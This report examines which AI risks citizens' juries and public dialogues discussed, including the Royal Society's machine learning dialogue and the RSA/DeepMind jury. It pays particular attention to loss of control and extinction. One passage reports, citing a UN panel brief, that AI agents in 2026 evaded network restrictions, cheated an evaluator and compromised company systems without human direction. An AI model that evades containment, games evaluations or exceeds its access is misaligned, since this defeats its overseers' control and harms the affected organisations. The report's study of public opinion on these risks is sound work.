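# Which AI risks past citizens' juries and public dialogues discussed

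## What these public deliberations are and how a risk enters one

Public deliberation is a method for finding out what people think about an issue once they have had time to learn about it. An organiser gathers members of the public, gives them information, usually lets them question specialists, and asks them to discuss the issue over some hours or days before giving their views. Citizens' juries, public dialogues, panels and deliberative polls are all forms of public deliberation. *The use of public engagement for technological innovation* (d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) uses the wider term "public engagement", which also includes online games and the tracking of social media.

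Between 2016 and 2024, six well-known exercises dealt with AI. The first was that of the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, and Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) gives the results. The RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a separate charity, held a citizens' jury with money from the AI company DeepMind and described it in *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned two juries jointly with a health research centre. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit that helped to run them, lists their dates and size. Then came the Citizens' Biometrics Council of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which does research on data and AI, and the People's Panel on AI, which the campaign group Connected by Data convened around the UK's AI Safety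 Summit. Meta's forum on chatbots was by far the largest, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

| Exercise | Dates | Organiser and funder | Participants | Question or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning dialogue | January–March 2016 | Royal Society, which commissioned Ipsos MORI | 978 in a survey; smaller groups at two weekend events and two evening sessions | No single question: the risks and benefits of machine learning now and over the next 5–10 years |
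| Forum for Ethical AI (citizens' jury) | May–October 2018 | RSA; DeepMind paid | 25–29 | "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" |
| Juries on explaining AI decisions | February–March 2019 | ICO and a National Institute for Health Research centre in Manchester | 36, in two juries of 18 | What should people be told about how an AI system reached a decision, and is accuracy worth more than an explanation? |
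| Citizens' Biometrics Council | From 2020 | Ada Lovelace Institute | 50 | Which uses of biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, are acceptable? |
| People's Panel on AI | Autumn 2023 | Connected by Data | 11 | Follow the public events around the summit and recommend what should happen next |
| Community Forum on generative AI | 2023; results April 2024 | Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team | 1,545 | "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" |

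### Juries, dialogues and polls

The RSA acknowledges that no checklist defines a citizens' jury, but its report describes good practice. Between 12 and 24 people, usually chosen at random so that they broadly resemble the population, meet for two to seven days to consider one clear question. Expert witnesses present evidence from the main points of view and answer questions, ideally with an independent advisory group overseeing the choice of witnesses. The jurors finish with a report of their recommendations.

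The ICO's juries stayed close to that pattern, with randomly selected residents of Manchester and Coventry sitting for five days each. As in a poll, jurors also voted individually online after each scenario on how much an explanation mattered to them, according to HERC, a health-data research centre. The RSA had a market research company recruit its jurors, who heard 24 witnesses over four days spread across five months. *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) describes a more limited jury of 12 people that lasted one day and heard two witnesses, both co-authors of the study.

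A jury of this size is too small to be statistically representative of the nation. The RSA distinguishes representing a community from being representative of it. It asks jurors to speak for more than their own interests, as jurors in a criminal trial do, but does not claim that they hold views in the same proportions as the population.

A public dialogue is looser than a citizens' jury. For the Royal Society's dialogue, Ipsos MORI recruited people in the street to fill quotas for age, ethnicity and social background. The same participants attended a Friday evening and a full Saturday, in London or in Birmingham, and worked through case studies of machine learning in fields such as health, policing and poetry. Ipsos MORI chose an exploratory format because machine learning was complicated and it expected few people to know much about it. The participants were not asked for a verdict, and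 the researchers wrote their own account of the range of views they had heard.

In a deliberative poll, the method Meta's forum used, organizers ask a sample large enough for statistics the same questions before and after discussion, then report how the percentages changed. This gives much more reliable numbers than a jury can, but only on the questions in the questionnaire. A risk that nobody planned for is more likely to come up in a jury or a dialogue, where a participant can mention it and a note-taker can write it down.

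### Where a risk comes in and where it falls out

Organisers first narrow the range of risks through the question they set. The RSA picked automated decision systems with its advisory group, and picked the jury format because a set question would move the discussion away from the ethics of AI in general and towards practical conditions. That is a sensible way to get usable answers. But asking when it is appropriate to use a system assumes that somebody decides to use it and could decide otherwise, which leaves little room to discuss a system that nobody can stop. The ICO's question was narrower still. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, jurors had to weigh a more accurate system against one that could show how it reached its decision. The ICO had therefore chosen the risk (a decision nobody can explain) before the jurors met.

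Participants can still raise subjects outside a project's scope. The Royal Society's project kept to current uses and those of the next five to ten years, and its public events did not cover robotics, drones, jobs or automated decisions by government in any detail. Ipsos MORI reports that some of those subjects still "emerged spontaneously". A risk outside the scope is less likely to come up, so if it does, that is fairly good evidence that participants already had it in mind.

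Participants then learn what AI is from briefing materials, which include written packs, talks, case studies and demonstrations. Kennedy and colleagues gave their jurors a handout of key terms, then had them discuss four kinds of system (personalisation, voice assistants, data scoring and facial recognition) and list the benefits and risks of each. Someone asked to list the risks of a voice assistant will think about eavesdropping, and one juror pointed out that Alexa must always be listening for its name. Materials can also make participants less worried about a risk. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the ICO acknowledged that stressing the accuracy of AI systems without mentioning their limits may have led its jurors to trust the decisions and undervalue explanations.

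The same one-day jury provides the clearest case of a witness introducing a risk. In the morning, before any witness had spoken, jurors drafted criteria for trusting data-driven systems: openness about how companies use data, some individual control, and an easy way to opt out. Helen Kennedy then gave a talk on five benefits and five risks. Her last risk was technological dependency, in which people defer to a system because it looks objective and scientific. Most of the question time was spent on this risk. Afterwards the jurors added six criteria, four of which directly concerned dependency, for example that data should inform decisions without making them. None of the six reached the morning's top five, but the jury's final list of five included a demand that there always be "human fail-safes".

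Kennedy and colleagues take this as evidence that witnesses shape what juries conclude. They add that earlier research had not found such a preference, perhaps because nobody had offered it as an option. There was only one jury of 12, with no second jury that went without the talk for comparison, so we can't tell how much the talk changed the final list. But jurors had a morning to think of human fail-safes and put them on the list only after a witness had raised the problem they address.

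A witness can also discourage jurors from discussing a risk. Early in the RSA's jury, jurors heard in the introduction to key terms that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away and might never be possible, which gave anyone worried about such systems a reason to drop the concern.

Participants raise worries of their own, often vaguely. Before Kennedy's talk, one of her jurors found data scoring trustworthy for now but said "in the future it scares me what it could become". The chapter does not record what the juror thought data scoring might become, so classifying the remark as a worry about runaway AI would be a guess.

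Facilitators also affect how a risk is discussed and recorded. In the one-day jury, the facilitator, Robin Steedman, asked jurors to clarify their suggestions and worded the notes. The authors accept that she influenced the record, even though she tried to add nothing to it. Facilitators can also steer a discussion deliberately. Anxiety about machines taking jobs came up throughout the RSA's sessions, and the RSA advises containing such a concern so that it does not crowd out the question. Its facilitators acknowledged the worry and then reminded jurors of their task, which hung on the wall throughout. This is good chairing from the organiser's point of view, but it makes the time spent discussing a risk a poor measure of how much it troubled people.

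The last step is writing the report, and good practice is for the jurors to write it. The RSA instead summarised each session itself, read the summary back to the jurors for their agreement at the start of the next session, and wrote the final report from those summaries. This protects jurors against misquotation, but it does little to recover remarks that the summaries left out, and people outside the room mostly have only the published report to rely on. In a 2018 report that Kennedy and colleagues quote, the RSA acknowledged the general problem that jury discussions tend to be "framed from the top down".

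### Three things that "control" can mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by independent experts, published in February 2026, describes loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that compares definitions. Neither wording covers a system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off.

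Other official definitions are easier to satisfy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It announced the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. The difference matters for the case that prompted the brief. Between May and July 2026, according to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents under training and evaluation at OpenAI got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.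 People stopped the activity, so it falls short of the Safety Report's definition, but for some weeks it looked much like what the panel's definition describes. All six public exercises took place before this, when loss of control was still something researchers predicted.

The stricter definition works better for reading old jury reports because it excludes ordinary malfunctions. Loss of control here means AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Extinction means the death of all humans as a result of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats extinction as the most extreme outcome of loss of control, and experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible. The two still need separate counts, since a person can fear losing control of AI without expecting everyone to die, or fear that someone will use an AI they control to kill everyone.

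Most of the "control" discussed in public deliberations is everyday control, meaning a person's power to see, refuse, challenge or overrule a particular system, decision or use of data. The final criteria of the jury that Kennedy and colleagues ran include both common forms. The criterion "Individuals retain an element of control" was about updating and deleting one's data and opting out, while the human fail-safes were about a person checking what a machine decides. A search for the word "control" would find the first but miss the second, and neither is about loss of control.

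Over-reliance is hard to classify. The Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. A juror who worries about a doctor trusting the computer too much is talking about everyday control. That worry becomes one about passive loss of control only if the juror imagines a society that can no longer take back the power to make its own decisions.

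Some papers criticize the concept of loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that writing on the subject often fails to define control, and argues that humans could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that talk of loss of control presents a company's failures as a technical mystery and draws attention away from its legal liability. Many jurors might well have agreed with them, but a participant who asks who pays when a company's system goes wrong is asking about accountability, so the remark does not count as one about loss of control.

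### Who raised it

Each mention is classed by which risk the speaker meant, using the definitions above, and by who raised that risk first. A risk is organiser-raised if it appeared in the question, the briefing materials or a witness's talk before any participant mentioned it, however strongly participants took it up afterwards. It is participant-raised if a participant brought it up before any organiser or witness did. If the record does not show the order, or the words could mean more than one risk, the mention is left as unclear.

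A risk counts as participant-raised if the exercise had not yet put that particular risk to participants, even if it had introduced the general subject. For example, a witness may bring up general AI by saying that human-level AI is decades off. If a juror then asks what happens if nobody can turn it off, the juror has raised loss of control. The label doesn't mean that participants came up with the risk themselves, since they may have encountered it in films or the news.

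Three invented remarks show how this works. Suppose a juror says on the first morning, before any talk, "One day these things will run themselves and there'll be no getting them back." This remark is about loss of control and counts as participant-raised. In the second example, a witness mentions scientists who fear AI could wipe out humanity, and a panel member says the next day, "I couldn't sleep for thinking about the extinction thing." This remark is about extinction and counts as organiser-raised, although the reaction is the panel member's own. In the third, a report prints the line "We're losing control of all this" in a chapter on data sharing, without giving the session or date. The speaker may have meant personal data or the machines, and the report doesn't include what was said beforehand, so both the risk and who raised it are unclear.

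## The Royal Society's machine learning dialogue, 2016–2017

The Royal Society started a project on machine learning in November 2015 and wanted evidence of public opinion to inform its policy work. Machine learning means programming a computer to find patterns in data and improve with practice, instead of giving it fixed instructions for every step. To gather the evidence, Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes between 22 January and 8 February 2016. It then held weekend dialogues with 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham, and evening groups with ten people in Oxford, chosen because they were comfortable with technology, and eight in Huddersfield who relied heavily on public services. It also ran an online community, which 244 people signed up for, with five weeks of activities spread over three months.

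Only the 73 people in the dialogues and evening groups deliberated face to face. Members of the Royal Society's expert working group joined the discussions, according to its April 2017 summary, *Machine learning*. The survey mostly recorded first reactions, since only 9% of respondents had heard of machine learning. The online members had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. But Ipsos MORI used the online community largely to explore concerns in more detail, so darker worries were likely to come up there.

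### A horizon of ten years

The project looked only five to ten years ahead, which was reasonable for a body hoping to influence policy and kept the discussion on systems participants could picture. This limit also excluded general AI, meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks people can.

The workshops used case studies from eight fields:

- art (poetry written by an algorithm)
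- transport (driverless vehicles)
- finance (spotting fraud, and warning customers who are about to overspend)
- crime (predicting where it will happen)
- social care (robots in the home)
- health (cancer screening, and voice analysis to detect Parkinson's disease or mental illness)
- education (online courses tailored to the student)
- marketing (tailored adverts)

The case studies Ipsos MORI used touched on two of the areas that the exercise did not cover in detail, robotics and automated decisions by government. The social care case study was about robots, and the crime one was about where the police should send officers.

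The survey also covered eight examples, but it had speech recognition and military robots instead of education and art. The only military example in the exercise therefore appeared only in the survey, where respondents could not discuss it.

| Use of machine learning | Benefits bigger than risks | Risks bigger than benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition to catch criminals | 61% | 15% |
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 54% | 13% |
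| Analysing medical records to help diagnosis | 40% | 30% |
| Robots in the home, for example caring for older people | 38% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 45% |
| Adverts based on web browsing | 24% | 28% |
| Robots for the armed forces that make their own decisions | 22% | 48% |
| Computers that invest in the stock market | 18% | 41% |
| Machine learning in general | 29% | 29% |

The remaining respondents thought the risks and benefits were equal or didn't know. Military robots worried the most people. Richer respondents were generally more favourable than poorer ones towards the other uses, but 56% of those in the highest social grades thought military robots did more harm than good, compared with 37% in the lowest.

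It is unclear which military risk the 48% had in mind. They may have feared machines beyond control, but they may instead have been thinking of a robot that shoots the wrong person, or of governments that go to war more readily when no soldiers are at risk. The question about machine learning in general had also presented the danger as one of error, when interviewers told people that "the learning process of a computer is not always perfect". The military figure therefore reflects responses to a worry that the organisers raised.

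### Harm, replacement, depersonalisation and restriction

Ipsos MORI sorted the workshop participants' concerns into four types: that machine learning could harm people, replace them, make their experiences less personal, or restrict their choices. It worded each as a fear about "me", although participants often discussed society as a whole.

The typical example of harm was the driverless car. Participants wanted proof that it could cope with icy roads, heavy rain and objects that suddenly appeared in its path. In Birmingham, participants compared a year in which human drivers caused 1,000 deaths with one in which malfunctioning driverless cars caused 500. Many felt that halving the deaths was not enough and wanted an assurance that driverless cars would cause no accidents.

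Medical diagnosis could also kill people if it went wrong, yet participants rated it low in risk. The briefing materials probably helped. They described a Stanford model that measured 6,642 features of breast cancer and the surrounding tissue and found new ones that better predicted how a patient would fare. Doctors had looked at three features. Ipsos MORI calls this example crucial in persuading many participants that machine learning could work at all. Participants also expected experienced doctors to check the results.

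Workshop participants generally saw more risk in machines that moved about in the physical world than in software. A news article (Rodriguez, 2017) mistakenly attributed this fear of robots to "people in Britain" and to the survey. In the survey, more people thought the benefits of home robots outweighed the risks than thought the opposite.

The risk of replacement included losing both jobs and skills. As examples of lost skills, participants mentioned map reading and remembering phone numbers, which smartphones had already made unnecessary.

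Participants meant two things by depersonalisation. Some feared losing activities they loved. A Birmingham participant who said poetry had saved their life was unhappy about machines writing it, and a London participant asked whether anyone would want a driverless Formula One race. Others feared losing human contact, and imagined a doctor's appointment becoming a visit to a room with a computer in it.

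The worry about restriction came from a belief that people are too unpredictable for a machine to understand, so it would put them in the wrong category and limit what they could do. One London participant imagined children being given a course and a future career based on their data. The idea of a bank's computer warning customers not to spend money annoyed people for a similar reason. "I feel like I'd want to buy the shoes just to spite it," said someone in Oxford. The speaker was objecting to everyday control, but expected to be able to ignore the machine.

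### Jobs came up anyway

Employment was not a planned topic, but participants in every group repeatedly raised concerns about job loss. People of all ages and backgrounds talked about it, many with their own jobs in mind. They compared machine learning with the automation that had replaced car workers, but thought it could spread much further because so many industries could use it. In Oxford, one participant said that a mortgage adviser might already do little more than type a customer's details into an algorithm and read out the results. A small but vocal minority believed that the whole purpose of the technology was to replace people.

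The report does not give the order in which people spoke. But Ipsos MORI found that some subjects outside the plan came up spontaneously, so job loss is best classed as a risk that participants raised.

Participants brought up job loss without being asked about it, so the agenda did not prevent them from bringing up loss of control too. Their silence is some evidence that loss of control was not a pressing worry for them. This evidence is weaker than the talk about jobs might suggest, because job loss was more familiar. Participants had used self-checkouts and seen a machine do a cashier's work, but none had come across a computer system that its owners could not switch off, and no case study involved one.

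### Robots, and who gets the final say

When participants first heard the words "machine learning", they often pictured robots that could learn. The only fictional figure named by anyone quoted in the dialogue report is Big Brother, whom an Oxford participant associated with a supermarket's product recommendations. Nobody quoted mentions the Terminator, although *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) describes the machines in Western stories as predominantly "hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator". The Royal Society wrote that piece to announce a review it published with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

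Some people instead reacted to the idea of a learning robot with disbelief. "There's no way a computer can learn to make its own decisions," said one person in Birmingham. Someone who believes that has little reason to fear a computer's decisions. After more discussion, most participants concluded that machine learning was different from artificial intelligence, because people had to supply the data and program the machine first. (The Society's own summary calls machine learning a branch of AI.) Their description fit the systems in the case studies, but it made more independent AI look like a separate subject.

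Participants wanted people to make the final decision wherever a mistake could do serious harm. In medicine, they insisted that a human doctor review the diagnosis, decide on the treatment and talk to the patient. One London participant wanted a person involved for the sake of accountability, saying "you need someone to blame when it goes wrong".

Ipsos MORI also measured how much difference a human decision-maker made to people's comfort. It asked half of its survey sample to imagine a computer investing their retirement savings without any human authorising it. The other half imagined the same computer, but with an investment adviser who decided whether to go ahead. The share who were "not at all comfortable" was 44% without the adviser and 25% with one. Even with the adviser, 62% were either not very comfortable or not at all comfortable.

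Members of the online community wanted people to be able to override a machine and take control at any time. This comes close to discussing loss of control, but it assumes that the override will work, which someone worried about loss of control would doubt. The organisers' transport case study also raised the reverse possibility, that a driverless car might override its driver, for example by braking. Online members were almost twice as uncomfortable about riding in a fully driverless car or taxi as they were about being overridden in this way.

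The people in the dialogue had made human control a condition because they did not take it for granted, but news coverage of the Society's wider work presented it as a reassurance. The International Business Times' *Will robots take over our jobs?* included "Humans will always be in control" among its key points.

### The obedient machine

A participant in London imagined those in power facing a choice "between a disobedient human and an obedient robot", and predicted that soon "anyone who speaks out against the system will be sent off by a machine". Ipsos MORI links the remark to a minority who thought government and business wanted more control over people, and saw machine learning as a way to get it.

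This is close to the opposite of loss of control. The London participant expects the machines to work perfectly and obey their owners. Robots won't refuse orders as people can, so a government with enough of them no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A better off switch would not help, because it would belong to the government, and making AI more obedient could even make things worse.

Other participants had milder versions of the same worry. A few thought predictive policing could lead to a police state, and some expected banks to move from advising customers about their spending to controlling it. No case study dealt with robots that punish dissent, so the London participant seems to have raised that risk unprompted. The Society's short summary omits the fear of obedient machines and describes replacement as losing one's place at work or relying too much on machines.

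### Handing over control

In its chapter on weighing risks and benefits, Ipsos MORI reports that some participants focused on broader risks to society, "including relinquishing control to machines, or being replaced by them". This wording sounds like loss of control, but Ipsos MORI does not quote any participants to show what they meant.

The appendix on the online community repeats the idea more clearly. Members said that people weigh up risks for themselves every day, but with machine learning the machine does it for them, and they could not tell what data it had used or how well it had done the job. That is a worry about everyday control. It is unclear whether the participants in the earlier chapter meant the same or were thinking of a society that had handed over too much control.

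The talk about lost skills came closer to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control. One London participant summed up the whole discussion as "we're giving our responsibilities away to machines". Participants feared that people would permanently lose the ability to question information and reach their own conclusions, and that this would do widespread damage, especially if the technology broke down. Unlike the demand for a human doctor, this worry involved a change that people could not reverse. But "permanently" is Ipsos MORI's paraphrase, and the examples around it are calculators, online maps and people who trust the first result of an internet search. No quoted participant said that society could no longer take its decisions back from machines. It is a borderline case, which participants raised from their own experience.

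When online members discussed robots as carers, they pointed out another kind of imbalance, in strength and cognition, between a machine and a child or frail older person. They feared that the machine would make a poor decision and the person would be unable to protect themselves. They did not suggest that the machine might deliberately harm the person, or extend the comparison to adults in general.

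### Ethics that a machine teaches itself

In the last part of the workshops, participants discussed ethics and regulation. After hours of particular examples, they found it hard to talk about these in general terms. Most did not think of a machine as ethical or unethical, because they thought it only followed logic and rules. A London participant objected to giving a robot "free rein" when people themselves still disagreed about ethics.

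A participant in Birmingham then went further. If people teach a machine ethics and it goes on teaching itself, they asked, "might it not transform the ethics into something you didn't expect?" AI safety researchers worry about a similar problem called misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The participant's remark comes closer than any other in the report to explaining how people might lose control of an AI system. But it does not describe loss of control, because they did not say what the machine would do with its new ethics or whether anybody could correct it. The organisers probably introduced the subject of machine ethics, but the idea that the ethics might change seems to have been the participant's own.

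Ipsos MORI uses the quotation to illustrate a different concern, that people might not understand a machine's algorithms and so would not understand its ethics either. But the Birmingham participant was also talking about a machine's ethics changing, which could happen even if people had fully understood them at the start.

The rest of the policy discussion was closer to daily life. Participants wanted to know who held their data, whether companies sold it on, and why a bank had refused someone a mortgage. They wanted independent oversight, and some thought regulation in Britain alone would achieve little because development would move to countries with looser rules. A London participant worried that "you can only regulate things when there's a problem". The participant was speaking about regulation in general, but the objection would be serious if the problem could not be undone.

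Participants also expected machine learning to keep spreading regardless of their own views on it. One London poster carried the message that it was here to stay and people should get used to it. In the survey, only 8% wanted the government to act against its development, for example with laws to discourage research, while 71% wanted the government to either regulate or fund it.

### No extinction, and no machines seizing power

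The full report and its appendices contain no mention of AI causing human extinction and no remark that clearly describes AI systems escaping everyone's control. The phrase "taking over" appears, but in other senses. An Oxford participant used it about jobs and self-checkouts, Ipsos MORI used it about activities such as driving, and an online member wrote "TAKE OVER" in capitals when objecting to machines that would deprive patients of human contact. Some online members found machine learning scary or intimidating, or thought others might, but there is no record of exactly what scared them.

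When participants did talk about dangers to humanity as a whole, they hoped machine learning would reduce them by helping with climate change and with feeding a growing population. One person in Birmingham thought that, thanks to machine learning, "the fear of population growth could, in theory, be resolved".

Participants may still have mentioned a robot uprising. Ipsos MORI chose quotations to show feelings that a group shared or that a smaller number held strongly, and it cautions against using them to count views. The report could easily have left out a passing joke about killer robots, but it is much less likely to have left out a fear that took up much of a Saturday, particularly since it included one person's remark about obedient robots.

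The Society also commissioned research among "digital natives" aged 18 to 29, as Kantar's *Science Education Tracker 2019* (2020) notes. This 2017 study is probably the basis for a remark in a meeting summary from the Foundation for Science and Technology (2017) that young people typically understood machine learning intuitively but had the same range of responses as everyone else. Those responses ranged from comfort with new technology to a feeling that machine learning challenged what it means to be human. The summary is too brief to show whether any of the young adults talked about machines taking over.

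## The RSA and DeepMind citizens' jury, 2018–2019

The RSA asked its jurors one question: under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems? The Royal Society's participants had discussed a range of case studies and did not have to reach a verdict. The RSA's Forum for Ethical AI was a single jury of 25 to 29 people from across England and Wales. They met over a long weekend in May 2018 and again on Saturdays 2 June and 13 October. The RSA counts this as four days, while Asheem Singh, who co-wrote its final report, counts three and a half.

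The RSA's final report and its project page, *Forum for ethical AI*, describe one jury, though some of its publicity suggests there were several. When it launched the project, the RSA planned a series of juries on criminal justice and democratic debate, and a 2019 press release still refers to "citizens' juries". The RSA also held two workshops, in November 2018 and February 2019, where just over 20 young Black and minority ethnic people, mostly men, discussed facial recognition in policing. It thought that a jury resembling the whole population would drown out their experiences.

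DeepMind funded the jury, and the RSA designed and ran it. The launch announcement said the two would "co-produce a series of events". When a reader asked about commercial influence, the RSA replied that its own team was running the project, with an advisory board independent of DeepMind and Google. According to the final report, DeepMind commissioned the jury but had no role in devising or delivering it.

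DeepMind funded the project through its Ethics & Society unit, which *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) had introduced the previous autumn. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the unit's independent advisers included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for arguing that highly capable AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. None of the project's published documents show DeepMind trying to put this risk on the jury's agenda or keep it off.

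### From AI to automated decisions

The RSA started with a much wider list of subjects. In the 2018 position paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard set out five groups of ethical issues: AI safety, malicious use, personal data, accountability for algorithms, and effects on wealth and power. By AI safety they meant ensuring that autonomous systems do not inadvertently harm society. They also mentioned autonomous weapons and asked how much power over human life people should hand to AI.

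They thought any of these could make a good subject for public dialogue, but chose automated decision systems because public bodies were already trying them out and would probably use more of them. They defined an automated decision system as a computer system that makes or informs a decision about an individual or a business, which includes some systems that don't use AI. The definition focuses on the person whose case is being decided, such as a job applicant, a patient or a suspect. It leaves out weapons that pick their own targets and AI systems that cause harm without anyone having asked them for a decision.

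Balaram and colleagues narrowed the task further. They wrote that jurors would consider how government agencies could make the systems transparent, fair and accountable, but would "not be weighing in on whether these systems should be used". This fits awkwardly with the words "if any" in the jury's question, which invited jurors to reject the systems altogether.

The agenda also drew on a survey. In April 2018, a few weeks before the jury first met, YouGov asked 2,074 adults to pick up to two problems that most concerned them about automated decisions:

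| Problem | Chose it |
|---|---|
| AI lacks the empathy that important decisions need | 61% |
| People take less responsibility for the decisions they implement | 31% |
| Too little oversight or regulation to protect people from unfair decisions | 26% |
| Jobs could be lost | 22% |
| Existing biases could get worse | 18% |
| It isn't always clear how AI reaches a decision | 13% |

None of the survey's options was about people losing control of AI. Respondents who feared this could only choose "other", so the survey could not have put that fear on the jury's agenda. Only 1% of respondents chose "other". The RSA drew three issues for the jury from the results and its own research: transparency and explainability, agency and accountability, and fairness.

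When the British Science Association asked the public about such fears in a 2016 survey, 36% saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Involve, a public participation organisation, reported this finding in *Stimulating effective public debate on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a briefing for a roundtable it held with DeepMind while the RSA's project was under way.

There was a practical argument for the narrower subject. Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that specialists at the roundtables warned that discussing AI broadly led to an unfocused conversation, and recommended specific subjects such as credit scores or facial recognition. The RSA's jurors did produce detailed conditions that an employer or a hospital could apply, but before that they asked about much more than automated decisions.

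### Thirteen questions for the experts

The jurors began by discussing how they made decisions themselves, such as choosing a bank or deciding whether an elderly parent should go into residential care. Jess Montgomery, a policy adviser at the Royal Society, then helped to explain the key terms. She compared an algorithm to a recipe and described machine learning as "narrow AI", which can do a particular task but lacks the full range of human abilities.

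Jurors then came up with questions for the experts, and the RSA published 13 that it called technical. The table paraphrases them and classifies each in two ways. On the strict reading, a question is about loss of control only if it is most naturally understood as asking whether people might lose control of AI itself. The broad reading also includes questions that somebody worried about loss of control might well ask, even if they have a more ordinary explanation.

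| Juror's question | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone write a program at the start, or how do we keep control of these systems? | Everyday control | Loss of control |
| Is machine learning another word for AI? | None (terminology) | None (terminology) |
| How do you retrain an algorithm? | Data | Data |
| How do you choose the data that goes in, so that the outcomes are right? | Data | Data |
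| How can predictions about a community be accurate if the data doesn't represent it? | Data | Data |
| Are datasets refreshed? | Data | Data |
| How do we protect these systems from hacking? | Security | Security |
| AI is expert at one thing now, but will its intelligence become general? | General AI | General AI |
| How far will they take machine learning, and will it be "Terminator-style"? | Loss of control | Loss of control |
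| What if it learns in a way nobody intended? | Everyday control | Loss of control |
| Can you stop AI learning at some point, so that we keep control of it? | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| How do we stop AI becoming malicious, or people using it maliciously? | Security | Loss of control |
| Which jobs will automated decisions replace? | Jobs | Jobs |

Two of the 13 questions are about loss of control on the strict reading, and five are on the broad one. These counts leave out the question about general AI, because a person can wonder whether AI will become more versatile without fearing that it will escape control. Including it would raise the totals to three and six.

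In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network turns on the people who built it and tries to wipe out humanity. The juror may have been thinking of that whole story or just of a frightening robot, which an army could keep under perfect control. The juror was asking how far machine learning could go, so the machines' rebellion is the more natural meaning. This is also the only one of the 13 questions that might refer to extinction, but the juror did not mention everyone dying, so it is unclear whether it does.

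The question about stopping AI from learning is clearer, because the juror saw continued learning as the way people might lose control and wanted to know whether they could prevent it. Neither this juror nor the one who mentioned the Terminator said that lost control could never be regained, so even the strict reading requires inferring part of what they meant.

The other three are harder to classify. The question about unintended learning fits everyday control, because a hiring program that learns in an unintended way might only need correcting. But it also resembles the worry of the Birmingham participant in the Royal Society's dialogue, who asked what would happen if a machine changed the ethics people had taught it.

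The question about malice covers two dangers, a malicious AI and a malicious user. The question about who writes the program also has two parts, joined by "in other words". The RSA may have added the second part, about keeping control, to explain what the juror meant. That would fit its observation elsewhere in the session that some jurors, particularly older ones, found it hard to imagine how people could stay in control of machines that taught themselves.

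Montgomery had introduced the difference between narrow and general AI, and the juror who asked about general AI mentioned her by name, so the organisers raised that subject. The published briefing doesn't mention the Terminator or learning that goes out of control, so participants appear to have raised both questions that count under the strict reading.

These totals count questions, and the RSA does not say how many jurors shared each worry. One juror could have asked several of the questions. The RSA also published 28 other main questions, on law, transparency, explanations and accountability, and none of them describes AI escaping control. Loss of control was therefore a minority concern, accounting for two to five of the 41 questions, but jurors raised it early, during a session about a different subject. The RSA chose the Terminator question as one of four examples for its executive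 summary.

### How the worry faded

After the questions, the RSA listed ways organisations could respond. They could explain what citizens had control over, such as the data used in training, and they could test a system thoroughly before using it, then stop training it on new data. The second suggestion is a good answer to the juror who wanted to stop AI from learning, if the AI is something like a hiring program that an engineer can freeze. It doesn't address the questions about AI becoming malicious or how far machine learning could go. Most of the list was about everyday control over who is accountable for a system and what happens to people's data.

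The briefing's claim that general AI was at least decades away, and perhaps impossible, gave jurors a reason to think the larger problem could wait. The published version attributes the claim to experts but names none and mentions no disagreement among them. In December 2026 the claim looks far too confident, since the UN's scientific panel on AI has reported on AI agents that compromised two companies' systems without a human directing each step.

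Demonstrations then made general AI seem even more remote. In one session jurors tried the voice assistant Siri and AutoDraw, a tool that guesses what a user is drawing, and looked at a chapter of Harry Potter written with a predictive text keyboard. The RSA wanted to show different uses of AI, but noticed that the session also made some jurors less afraid of general AI, because they saw how hard it was to get even one narrow use right.

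The jurors' reaction was understandable, but the demonstrations only showed what a few clumsy consumer products could do in 2018. They were weak evidence of how quickly AI would improve, and even weaker evidence of whether people could control it once it had. Fear of general AI is also different from fear of losing control. Someone might conclude that general AI was a long way off and still want to know what would happen when it arrived.

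In its executive summary, the RSA claims that the process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns". It doesn't specify which ones, but the report describes jurors becoming less afraid only about general AI. By calling the concerns "alarmist", the RSA implies that they were exaggerated, but it never examines in the report whether they were. It contrasts them with "nuanced" concerns about transparency, explainability and clarity, two of which were part of an issue that the RSA had picked for deliberation before the jury met.

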